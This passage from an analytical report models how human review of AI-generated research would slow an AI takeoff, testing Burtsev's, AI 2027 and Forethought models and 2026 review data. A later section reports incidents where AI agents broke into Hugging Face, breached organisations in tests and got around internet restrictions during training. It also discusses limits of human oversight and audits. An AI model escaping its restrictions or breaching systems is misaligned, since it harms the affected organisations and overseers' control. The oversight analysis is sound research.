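Progress might keep accelerating even then. Trammell notes that AI researchers can become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Greater intelligence could bring more progress from each approved result, as better research taste could in the AI Futures Model. The limit on P mainly weakens the part of a takeoff that depends on running more and more copies.

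### Delay and lost gains

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closest to a takeoff model with a term for human review. Small improvements in AI lead to ever larger ones if:

R_AI = χ · a / σ > 1

In this equation, a is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. χ (chi) is the fraction of the potential gain that reaches the next AI system after losses in evaluation, training and deployment.

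Burtsev lists human review among the things that can lower χ, along with limited capacity for experiments and the need to run AI-written code securely. A company can keep its reviewers and still have a high χ if they evaluate the AI's contributions and pass them along efficiently.

The model also has a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. However fast the research goes, the effect of a small improvement can multiply at most R_AI-fold in each period of length τ. Burtsev sets τ at half a year. Adding a month of human evaluation would lengthen it to seven months and reduce the maximum rate of amplification by about a seventh. If the rest of the delay shrank to a week, the evaluation would make up about four-fifths of the total.

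Burtsev's model is the only one in this section that produces takeoff times. Burtsev places AGI halfway to the limit of current research methods and superintelligence 80% of the way there, and offers the results as illustrations, not forecasts. Without any feedback from AI to AI research, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years in the model.

The simulations assume that χ is 0.5 today and rises above 0.99 by the time AI reaches AGI. So the model can represent obstacles such as human review, but it assumes they have almost disappeared when takeoff starts. We solved the same equation with χ fixed at 0.5 to test how much this assumption matters. The second and third columns show the time from AGI to superintelligence.

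| Strength of feedback, a | χ rises towards 1, as published | χ stays at 0.5, our calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 years | 61 years |
| 3 | 12 years | 26 years |
| 6 | 2.7 years | 10 years |
| 15 | 0.45 years | 1.2 years |

With the three stronger levels of feedback, takeoff lasts between two and four times as long. It can still be fast, because half of a very large gain is still large. A fixed number of reviewers would limit takeoff more, since χ would fall as the AI produced more work. Burtsev says χ may depend on both the amount of work and the AI's ability, but in the simulations it depends only on ability.

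The rise in χ is an assumption that would be difficult to test. Only the product of χ and a affects the results, so the pace of progress alone can't distinguish an AI that contributes little from a very useful one whose work is held up in review. The model accounts for human review through χ and partly through the delay. Burtsev recommends measuring the strength of feedback and the fraction that gets through, but existing data don't separate them.

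A company that reviews its AI's work more slowly might also gain less time than its own χ suggests, because it could still benefit from progress at other organisations. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, none of three research organisations could sustain the acceleration alone, but they sustain it together by adopting one another's advances quickly enough. The step from AGI to superintelligence then takes 2.8 years.

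The constant half-year delay is doubtful too, because faster AI might shorten training and testing but would not shorten a fixed human evaluation. A rule that required human evaluation only from AGI onwards would also come too late to lengthen the step from AGI to superintelligence in the fastest published scenario. That step takes 0.45 years, which is less than the delay, so all the AI that contributes to it dates from before AGI.

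## How a review term changes the projected speed

Burtsev's simulations assume that obstacles such as human review almost disappear before takeoff starts. We can test the effect of continued review by adding it to the earlier models' equations. The effect depends heavily on the form of the review. If checking uses a fifth of all research effort, takeoff might last only 12% longer. If 5% of the human-only research time is review that never speeds up, the AI 2027 takeoff lasts almost eight times as long.

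The calculations in this section are our own unless we name another source. The amounts of review are illustrative, so the results aren't forecasts.

### Spending part of the effort on checking

Suppose a company always spends a share c of its research effort on checking. The research equation becomes:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · [(1 − c)·E]^λ

At every level of software, progress is (1 − c)^λ times as fast as it would be without the checking. Getting from one level to another therefore takes longer by a factor of:

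(1 − c)^(−λ)

With c at 20% and λ at 0.5, the factor is 1.12, so a one-year takeoff would last almost 13 and a half months. The table gives the extra time for other values. Its lowest λ is the one GATE uses for spending, and its highest is Chan and colleagues' estimate.

| Share of effort spent on checking | λ = 0.14 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 5% | 11% | 16% |
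| 20% | 3% | 12% | 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 10% | 41% | 100% | 164% |

These figures apply after full automation on a fixed stock of chips, when better software is the only source of extra research effort. If staff and chips are also growing for other reasons, the company loses less. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has recently tripled every year. At that rate, a company that gives up a fifth of its effort can replace it in about two and a half months, and its delay never exceeds that, whatever the value of λ.

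The figures also leave out the benefits of checking. If a fifth of the research would otherwise be wasted on faulty experiments, and checking prevents all of that waste, then spending a fifth of the effort on checking does not slow the research.

This kind of checking can't stop an acceleration, because it leaves r unchanged. Burtsev gets the same result in a different model, where lowering the baseline productivity of research changes the pace of progress but not whether small improvements grow into larger ones.

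### Waiting for each new model

Suppose people take four weeks to evaluate each new model before the company uses it for research. If takeoff involves six generations of models, the evaluations add 24 weeks. A three-year takeoff would then last 15% longer, and a six-month one would last almost twice as long.

The 24 weeks assume that research stops during each evaluation. In practice the company could keep working with the previous model. If the new model does research s times as fast as the old one, four weeks of work by the old model save 4/s weeks of work by the new one. Each evaluation then costs:

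4 · (1 − 1/s) weeks

Six evaluations delay progress by 12 weeks when each model is twice as fast as the last, and by about 22 weeks when each is ten times as fast. Evaluations therefore delay progress most when the new model is a big improvement, which is probably also when the company has most reason to evaluate it carefully.

This saving has a limit. If research becomes fast enough for the old model to build the next generation in less than four weeks, finished models start to wait for evaluation. If the company runs one evaluation at a time, it could then introduce at most 13 new models a year.

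In Burtsev's model, a delay of any length leaves the threshold for self-amplifying progress unchanged. A delay can therefore make an acceleration much slower without preventing it, as long as each generation can be a bigger improvement than the one before.

### A published test of a similar delay

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds a comparable delay to a takeoff model, although the delay comes from training. It examines what happens if AI has to be retrained before it benefits from better algorithms. This self-described rough research note gives two quite different answers.

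A short theoretical argument gives the more optimistic answer. Without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company also has to halve its training time, or training will limit the pace. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

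Retraining has a proportionally larger effect in a very fast takeoff. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software efficiency, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two.

The other answer comes from a simulation in which AI has just taken over all AI research. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model, though real software would reach some limit first.

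| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With a first training run of 100 days, roughly today's length, takeoff lasts about three times as long. Forethought attributes the gap between its two answers to when training runs get shorter. The theoretical argument assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI takes over, while the simulation starts with long ones.

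Much of the slowdown in the simulation seems to come from the computing power that retraining uses, rather than from the wait. The version without retraining uses all its computing power for research, while the version with retraining uses only half. That alone should double the length of takeoff, which accounts for almost all the difference in the 30-day column. In the 100-day column, the wait lengthens takeoff by a further factor of about 1.6.

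We can't apply the 20% figure to human review, because it depends on better algorithms making training faster. A company could still prepare for takeoff by shortening its evaluations beforehand, much as it could shorten its training runs.

Epoch AI's "superficial sensitivity analysis" of Davidson's model varies only the parameters already in it, so it can't measure the effect of a missing one.

### Adding review to AI 2027

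The April 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland is a good place to test the review share, h, because it states how long people would need for each step. Those human-only times are four, 19 and 95 years. We assume that a fraction h of each is review that always runs at human speed, while AI speeds up everything else as in the original forecast. If H is the human-only time and T is the calendar time without extra review, each step takes:

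h·H + (1 − h)·T

With the rising AI R&D progress multiplier, T comes to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years, close to the published medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16. The difference in the first step probably comes from the 15% chance that this step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the step's median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, which reduces T to 0.34 calendar years.

| Review share h | Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | Total |
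|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.85 years |
| 0.1% | 0.40 years | 0.32 years | 0.25 years | 0.97 years |
| 1% | 0.43 years | 0.48 years | 1.11 years | 2.0 years |
| 5% | 0.58 years | 1.23 years | 4.90 years | 6.7 years |

(The totals may differ slightly from the sums because we rounded the steps separately.)

Most of the delay comes from the last step. Without review it is the shortest of the three, but with h at 5% it takes up almost three-quarters of the total time. AI shrinks 95 years of human research to two months in this step, so even a tiny part that stays at human speed adds a lot of time. A review share of 11% doubles the length of the first step, 1.6% doubles the second, and only 0.17% doubles the third.

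The human-only times are rough guesses, but the proportional effect of review on each step doesn't depend on them. With h at 5%, the last step takes 31 times as long as it would without review, whether people would need ten years for it or a thousand. For a given h, the effect depends on how high the multiplier goes, so a modest allowance for delays in one model can correspond to very little review in another. Davidson lengthened his takeoff by about 30% to cover several kinds of delay. In the AI 2027 calculation, a review share of 0.2% would have the same effect.

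The published multipliers, as defined, would presumably count time spent waiting for approval, but we have to treat them as the speed-up of everything except review. Under that definition, Amdahl's law makes a multiplier of 2,000 impossible if more than 0.05% of the human-only time stays at human speed. Anyone who expects review to take a larger share at that stage therefore has to reject the published multiplier.

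### How fragile is the 6.7 years?

The total of 6.7 years depends on several assumptions about how people review the work. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps h at 5%.

| Changed assumption | Total length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.7 years |
| Review overlaps with other work | 6.1 years |
| Ten times as many reviewers, who work 3.2 times as fast in total | 2.7 years |
| Each doubling of cumulative research needs the same amount of review | 2.3 years |
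| More valuable experiments take no longer to approve | 1.6 years |
| People read a tenth of the work | 1.4 years |
| Reviewers speed up with the square root of the multiplier | 1.2 years |

Letting review overlap with other work makes little difference at this review share, because the reviewers soon fall behind and the AI has to wait anyway. Overlap helps more when there is less to review, and with h at 0.1% it removes almost the whole delay.

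Hiring more reviewers shortens takeoff to the extent that the company can divide the work among them. If ten times as many reviewers could together finish the work ten times as fast, takeoff would shorten to 1.4 years, the same as if reviewers read only a tenth of the work. The table instead assumes that adding reviewers makes each one less productive, about as much as adding researchers does when λ is 0.5.

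The projected speed depends even more on what is reviewed. The last step takes 95 human-only years largely because ideas have become harder to find, and that doesn't necessarily leave proportionally more to read. In the forecast, the company has done about 11 years' worth of research when the superhuman coder arrives, 15 when the superhuman AI researcher does, and 34 by the next milestone. If each doubling of this total needs the same amount of review, the last step needs about 0.8 years of review instead of 4.75.

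The row on more valuable experiments is based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply to the Amdahl's law objection. They argue that most of the multiplier's increase from 25 to 2,000 comes from better research taste. If experiments become 80 times as valuable but take no longer to approve, people need to approve far fewer of them for the same progress, and most of the delay disappears.

Measuring review by the amount of AI labour has the opposite effect. Superhuman AI researchers do 900 times as much work as the human staff (there are 30 times as many, each 30 times as fast) but produce 25 times the progress. During the 0.3 years of the second step, the AIs would do as much work as the human staff would do in about 270 years. If people had to spend an hour checking every 20 hours of AI labour, reviewing that step alone would take the whole staff more than 13 years.

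AI could also help reviewers by summarising results or pointing out suspicious code, which would lower h. In the last row, a hundredfold increase in the multiplier makes people ten times faster at reviewing, and most of the delay disappears.

Adding h to the first step may count some review twice, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 already includes the time scientists spend analysing results. If the whole 5% is already included, the first step takes 0.53 years instead of 0.58, so double counting has almost no effect on the total.

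A more serious problem is that we added up medians. By the published median dates, the whole takeoff takes 13 months, but the steps in our calculation without review add up to about ten months, probably because each step's distribution has a long tail of slow outcomes. One slow step can add many years, far more than the few months a fast step can save. The upper end of the 80% range for the last human-only time is a million years, so even a review share of 0.1% could add a thousand years to such an outcome. The totals in our tables are probably lower than the medians a full simulation would produce.

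The forecast also includes an example with lower returns to research, in which the second step takes 60 human-only years. The same rule gives 560 human-only years for the third step. Setting h to 1% would lengthen the two steps combined from 1.9 years without review to about eight. With the original median times, the same h would lengthen them from less than half a year to 1.6 years.

A company could also keep a 5% review share for the first two steps and stop reviewing before the last, in which case takeoff would take about two years. Catalini and colleagues expect companies across the economy to face pressure to deploy unverified work instead of slowing down. In the AI 2027 calculation, the company would save the most time by dropping review just before the step that produces superintelligence.

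### When AI can't replace the reviewers' hours

The AI 2027 calculation takes the milestones and their multipliers as given, so it can't show whether review would stop progress from accelerating. For that we need to put a fixed number of review hours inside the feedback loop. Let M be the amount of AI research effort, which starts at 1, and let review have a weight of 10%:

research effort = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1)

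This is Amdahl's law with h = 10%, or equivalently a CES production function with ρ = −1. Research effort starts at 1 and cannot exceed 10.

Progress accelerates by itself when the loop gain is above 1. Assume that it would be 1.5 if AI did all the research, well above the 0.56 that we get from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. We then multiply it by the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI effort, which is:

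0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1·M)

This elasticity starts at 0.9, so the loop gain starts at 1.35 and progress accelerates. As M grows, the fixed review hours limit the benefit more, and the elasticity falls. At M = 4.5, the elasticity is two-thirds, the loop gain is exactly 1, and the acceleration ends. By then, research effort has risen only 3.3-fold. After that, progress continues but slows unless something outside the loop, such as more staff, speeds it up.

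A smaller weight on review delays the end of the acceleration but does not prevent it. At a weight of 1%, the acceleration ends when M reaches about 50 and research effort has risen 33-fold. Stronger feedback also delays the end. With the original 10% weight and a loop gain of 2 before the adjustment, the acceleration lasts until M = 9.

We can illustrate the effect on takeoff speed using the research equation with λ at 1 and β at two-thirds, which gives the same loop gain of 1.5. Software efficiency initially doubles every four months, and M grows in proportion to it.

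| Improvement in software efficiency | No review | Review weight of 1% | Review weight of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 100-fold | 14 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1,000-fold | 16 months | 24 months | 100 months |

Even the stricter review requirement adds only about two months to the first tenfold improvement in software efficiency, but it adds a total of seven years by the time software is 1,000 times as efficient. Someone watching the early part of this takeoff could easily conclude that review hardly mattered.

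The result depends strongly on how well AI labour can make up for missing review. The next table keeps the 10% weight and changes only ρ.

| Setting ρ | Increase in AI effort at which acceleration ends | Ceiling on research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | None |
| −0.5 | 20-fold | 100 times |
| −1 | 4.5-fold | 10 times |
| −2 | 2.1-fold | 3.2 times |

Davidson uses ρ = −0.5 for research tasks in general, and the AI Futures Model uses ρ = −2 for coding tasks. Neither value comes from data on review. If people have to approve every result before anyone can use it, AI labour can't make up for missing review, and ρ should be far below −2. If unreviewed work is only somewhat less reliable, a value closer to zero seems more realistic.

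Cunningham and colleagues expect a company that minimises its costs to spend its budget in proportion to these elasticities. With ρ at −1, such a company would spend 10% of its research budget on reviewers at the start and a third by the end of the acceleration. A rapid rise in spending on review might therefore be an early sign of the limit, unless companies let work wait for review instead.

Having twice as many equally good reviewers would double the ceiling on research effort, but a company would have to keep hiring at an accelerating rate to keep up with accelerating AI. Alternatively, each reviewer could get through more work. With a loop gain of 1.5 before the adjustment, progress can keep accelerating if the review time needed per unit of work falls by at least 37% each time AI effort doubles, either because AI helps with the review or because people check a smaller sample.

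In Liang's simulations, verification takes 0.05 units of effort per decision with ordinary AI and 0.02 with a more capable one. That reduction would meet the condition if AI effort grew no more than about fourfold over the same period. Liang chose both figures as inputs, so they aren't evidence of how quickly review time falls in practice.

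## How the models compare and how large a review term should be

No published takeoff model lets a user enter an amount of human review and see how the projected speed changes. Most include review in a broader quantity while people still do part of the research, then leave it out once AI can do all of it.

| Model | Review before full automation | Review after full automation | Could a user add a review term? |
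|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Part of human labour and of r | Absent | Only roughly, through ρ; lasting review needs new equations |
| GATE | Part of λ and the starting research budget | The same | Only roughly, by lowering λ |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Part of the first multiplier and the human-only times | Absent | Yes, by keeping a share of the human-only times at human speed |
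| AI Futures Model | Part of coding labour, research taste and measured uplift | Absent | Partly, by capping automation of coding or lengthening training |
| Kwa's simplified model | Part of human labour | Never reaches full automation | Yes, by capping the share of research AI can do |
| Eth and Davidson, Whitfill and Wu | Not covered | Absent | Yes, with a term like the one for scarce compute |
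| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of human labour and of u, the effect of better AI on research effort | The same | Partly, by lowering u; a wait needs a new term |
| Burtsev | Part of χ, the fraction of gains that gets through, and of the delay | The same, but the losses almost vanish | Yes, by holding χ down or lengthening the delay |
| Trammell | Not covered | Absent | Yes, by limiting P, the capacity to coordinate researchers |
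| Liang | A term of its own | Disappears if AI supplies its own judgement | Already has one, but gives no takeoff speed |
| Catalini and colleagues | A term of its own, mostly a cost | AI may do the checking instead | Already has one, but gives no takeoff speed |

GATE, Burtsev's model and the model of Cunningham and colleagues are exceptions to the pattern, because the quantities that include review stay in their equations after full automation. None of the models treats review as an optional step.

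### Reasons to leave review out

The simplest argument against a separate review term is that checking is a research task that AI will learn like the others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of code changes read by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84% by April 2026. The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that AI checking will work best where something outside the model, such as a proof checker, can test the answer, though that doesn't help with choosing what is worth testing.

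But companies may not trust AI to review research as soon as it is able to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody shows that it is adequate. They know of no leading AI company that uses scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors) in its real operations. Suppose that in 2028 AI learns to review research as well as people do, but companies don't trust it to do so until 2030. A model that tracks only ability would leave out two years of human review, probably when research was moving fastest.

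Companies might stop checking AI before they have good reason to trust it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a July 2025 workshop that included researchers from the leading companies. They expect faster research to leave less time for human review, and competition to push companies to automate as fast as possible, even if they dislike the effects. There are already signs of this. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. We can't tell from two people's remarks how common the practice is.

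A company that drops review can also bring it back, for example after an accident. A forecast that assumes no review depends on the company's decision, and readers would learn more from seeing the result with and without review.

A third argument is that people can check a sample, or share the work among more reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. If nobody can explain the work, the company pauses any release that depends on it. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. At the suggested limit of 90 minutes each, those audits would last 135 hours, plus preparation, however much work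 the AI had produced.

An audit of this kind can reveal that a company has lost track of its research, but it would probably miss a single sabotaged code change. A company worried about rare, serious faults has to read more as its AI writes more. Sharing that work among more people also has limits. At the company studied by He and colleagues, code changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

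Another reason to leave review out is that measured speed-ups already include the hours people spend checking, so a separate term would count those hours twice. This holds for the period measured but can fail when a modeller extrapolates, because the speed-up may depend on people checking less. In the same study, output per developer doubled while the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If that share kept falling at the same rate relative to total output, it would reach 1% after a further 260-fold increase in output. That is close to the 250-fold speed-up in the AI 2027 forecast for a superintelligent AI researcher, so a modeller who extends the output trend that far is also assuming that careful review almost disappears.

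Finally, some models estimate how fast progress could go, rather than how fast it will go. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on this basis, so it is correct to leave out purely precautionary review. But this only justifies setting the term for such review to zero by default. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Lifland and others for a mandatory lag before a company may use a new model for AI research. Estimating that rule's effect requires a takeoff model with a setting for the lag.

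The arguments give good reason to doubt that review will always limit progress, but several of them depend on what companies decide to do, so they are weak reasons to deny users the choice.

### How much people reviewed in 2026

The best data on review come from outside the leading AI companies. A study by He et al. followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, and by the end of the study it labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-written.

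The table shows how the company reviewed the extra work. We calculated the last column from the published shares and the 3.1-fold rise in code changes, so it is approximate.

| Type of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes by April 2026 | Increase in the number of changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4-fold |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7-fold |
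| AI review | 19% | 84% | 14-fold |

The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and commented reviews per person rose by only about a tenth. The median reviewer still wrote around three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the company had required written comments on 39% of changes, and reviewers had written no more comments than they did, output could have risen only 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Reviewers might have written more under a strict rule.

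Review also took longer. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. Among changes that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved code to completion before the surge in output. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all changes together, the threshold for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026, because more of the work bypassed careful review.

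A wait of 73 hours matters only if the next step depends on the change being reviewed. Ten such changes in a row would take a month, but an engineer with other work to do might lose no time. The figure also includes some of the time spent writing the code, so we can't use it directly as a review delay.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes from 224 organisations on GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose 2.8-fold. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Multiplying these figures suggests that comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose by up to 30%. The estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average, and the comment rates cover only changes that a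 person reviewed.

The share of changes that people reviewed at all held up better, staying at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. Among 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, it fell from around 50% to below 30%, although it fell less in projects that were active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, found that in open-source work people closed most changes made jointly by humans and AI without any explicit review.

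In both of the larger datasets, people wrote about as many review comments as before while output multiplied. This fits a model in which the supply of careful human review is nearly fixed and companies cope by checking less of each unit of work. But comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because AI may now fix the small problems that reviewers used to comment on, and a reviewer can read code carefully without writing anything.

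### What AI companies' figures imply

To turn such data into a review share, h, we need to know how much time people spend on review and how much more they achieve with AI:

h = share of working time spent on review / overall gain in output

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time reviewing and produce four times as much as they would without AI. Reviewing each unit of research then takes 10% of the time people would have needed to do the whole unit without AI. So h is 10% if AI can't make the reviewing any faster, and lower if it can.

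People can't spend more than all of their time on review, so a reported gain in output sets an upper limit on h. The fourfold gain in Anthropic's March 2026 poll implies that h was at most 25%. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in METR's later investigation implies at most 8%. Both gains are self-reported, and if staff overestimated them, the true limits are higher. The figures also reflect the checking the company chose to do, which may be less than safe work requires.

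An upper limit of 8% on h still allows very different takeoff lengths. In the AI 2027 calculation, an h of 5% makes takeoff almost eight times as long, while an h of 0.1% lengthens it by about a seventh. Both values are compatible with the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff have reported.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer gives a similar limit. If engineers still read every line at their 2024 speed, reading would take eight times as long. That would be possible only if reading took less than an eighth of their working time in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and reading time may not rise in proportion to lines of code. Its report that human review has become a bottleneck shows that the limit is real, but doesn't include the hours or waiting times needed to set h.

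One of the company's examples comes closer. In April 2026, Claude completed more than 800 fixes that made a type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the engineer spent no more than a month on it, human oversight took at most about 2% of the time a person would have needed. In the AI 2027 calculation, an h of 2% would stretch takeoff from about ten months to just over three years.

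This was a showcase project, though, and success was easy to measure by whether the errors stopped. Other engineers may also have reviewed the fixes. Research that needs more judgement would probably take more checking.

People may also need to correct AI less often as it improves. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly completes the task without needing corrections, so the share of sessions that didn't meet this standard fell from 74% to 24%. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and the figures don't measure the time people spent reading work that turned out to be fine.

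OpenAI has published a different measure, the share of successful agent tasks that needed human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that this share was still more than half for tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The measure doesn't include how long people spent helping. If the hours refer to the time a person would need, and half of all six-hour tasks required help, then ten minutes of help on each of those would average about 1.4% of the human-only time across all the tasks. An hour of help would average about 8%.

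Some of that help was presumably guidance, not checking. Bodkin and colleagues note that an intervention rate doesn't distinguish people who understand the AI's code from people who just ask it to try again when something fails.

### Measurements that could set the term

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track. The most useful one for estimating h is researcher time allocation. Software would classify what researchers are doing on their screens, with separate categories for activities such as reviewing AI outputs, debugging them, writing code and running experiments. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each. The method would miss thinking done away from the computer, and some employees would object to being watched.

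A single measurement of the share of time researchers spend on review would still mix lasting review with review that better AI will soon make faster. Two measurements could begin to separate them. For example, researchers might spend 40% of their time on review when AI makes them four times as productive, and 60% when it makes them eight times as productive. Review would take up more of their day, but review time per unit of research would have fallen from 10% to 7.5% of the time that research would take without AI. The lasting part could be at most 7.5%, and further measurements would show whether review time per unit was still falling.

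It could also start to rise, because AI might use unfamiliar mathematics or make errors that people find hard to notice, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to review it. However, Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave detailed logs, which should make their work easier to check than a person's.

The other available measures can inform different parts of a review term.

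| Measure | Could it set h? | What else it could tell a modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Yes, combined with the overall gain in output | Whether review per unit of research is falling |
| Records of faults in AI's work and who checked it | No | What fraction of the work people check, and what they miss |
| Lists of actions that need human approval | No | Which steps have to wait for a person |
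| Surveys on AI's role in major decisions | No | Whether people still decide on training runs and releases |
| Reviews and comments per person | No, without hours | How far companies reduce checking as output grows |
| Code output or productivity gains | Only an upper limit | How quickly the amount of work to check is growing |
| Share of tasks that need intervention | No, without the length and purpose of each one | Whether AI needs help less often |

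Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider time allocation and approval lists among the easiest ways for companies to start tracking oversight. None of their 14 measures records how long a finished model or code change waits for approval. Companies could calculate this from the date the work was ready and the date somebody approved it. Recording why the work waited would also help, because an overloaded reviewer and a deliberate safety check have different effects as AI gets faster.

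### What the 2026 pauses say about waiting time

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

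Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A broader pause followed at OpenAI in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models and their use of tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The length of the pause therefore depends on OpenAI's confidence, which is hard to represent as a fixed number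 of weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes hold back AI that could be working. They also weaken the argument that competition will always remove such delays, since the two companies were competing closely when they paused. But the pauses were responses to accidents, not routine reviews, and other research could continue. Some of the time presumably went into building safeguards, which better AI could help with. We therefore can't count all of each pause as human review, or assume that every new model will come with a pause.

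They do suggest that a wait of a few weeks is a realistic case to test. If research stopped during the wait, two weeks would add about 8% to a six-month model generation but 50% to a four-week one.

Regulation could make occasional pauses routine. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The effect on takeoff speed would depend on how often a company had to make a safety case and whether it could prepare one during training. If people had to examine new evidence each time, the wait might not shrink as the AI got faster.

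Delays to public releases are weaker evidence. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research, so a late release doesn't necessarily slow the feedback loop.

### Values to try

The evidence is too limited for a single best estimate of h, but it can help in choosing values to test. Zero represents a company that stops reviewing or hands review to AI. A value of 1% or 2% fits Anthropic's error-fixing project, if its engineer's time was the only human review. A value of 5% allows for more careful checking and still fits a twelvefold gain in productivity. A value above 8% is plausible only if the reported gains are too high or companies are checking much less than they should.

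A fixed wait for each new AI model needs its own setting. Waits of zero, two and four weeks would cover the shorter pauses of 2026, and a longer wait would represent a company that stops until it has new safeguards. The modeller should let the company keep working with its previous AI model during the wait, unless the rule being tested forbids that.

A model should also separate the date when review ends from the date when AI becomes able to do the reviewing. One run could end both requirements at full automation, as most existing models implicitly do, and another could keep them until superintelligence. If the two runs give similar takeoff speeds, the dispute about trust has little effect on that model's forecast. If the runs differ by years, the forecast depends on a decision that can't be predicted from current data.
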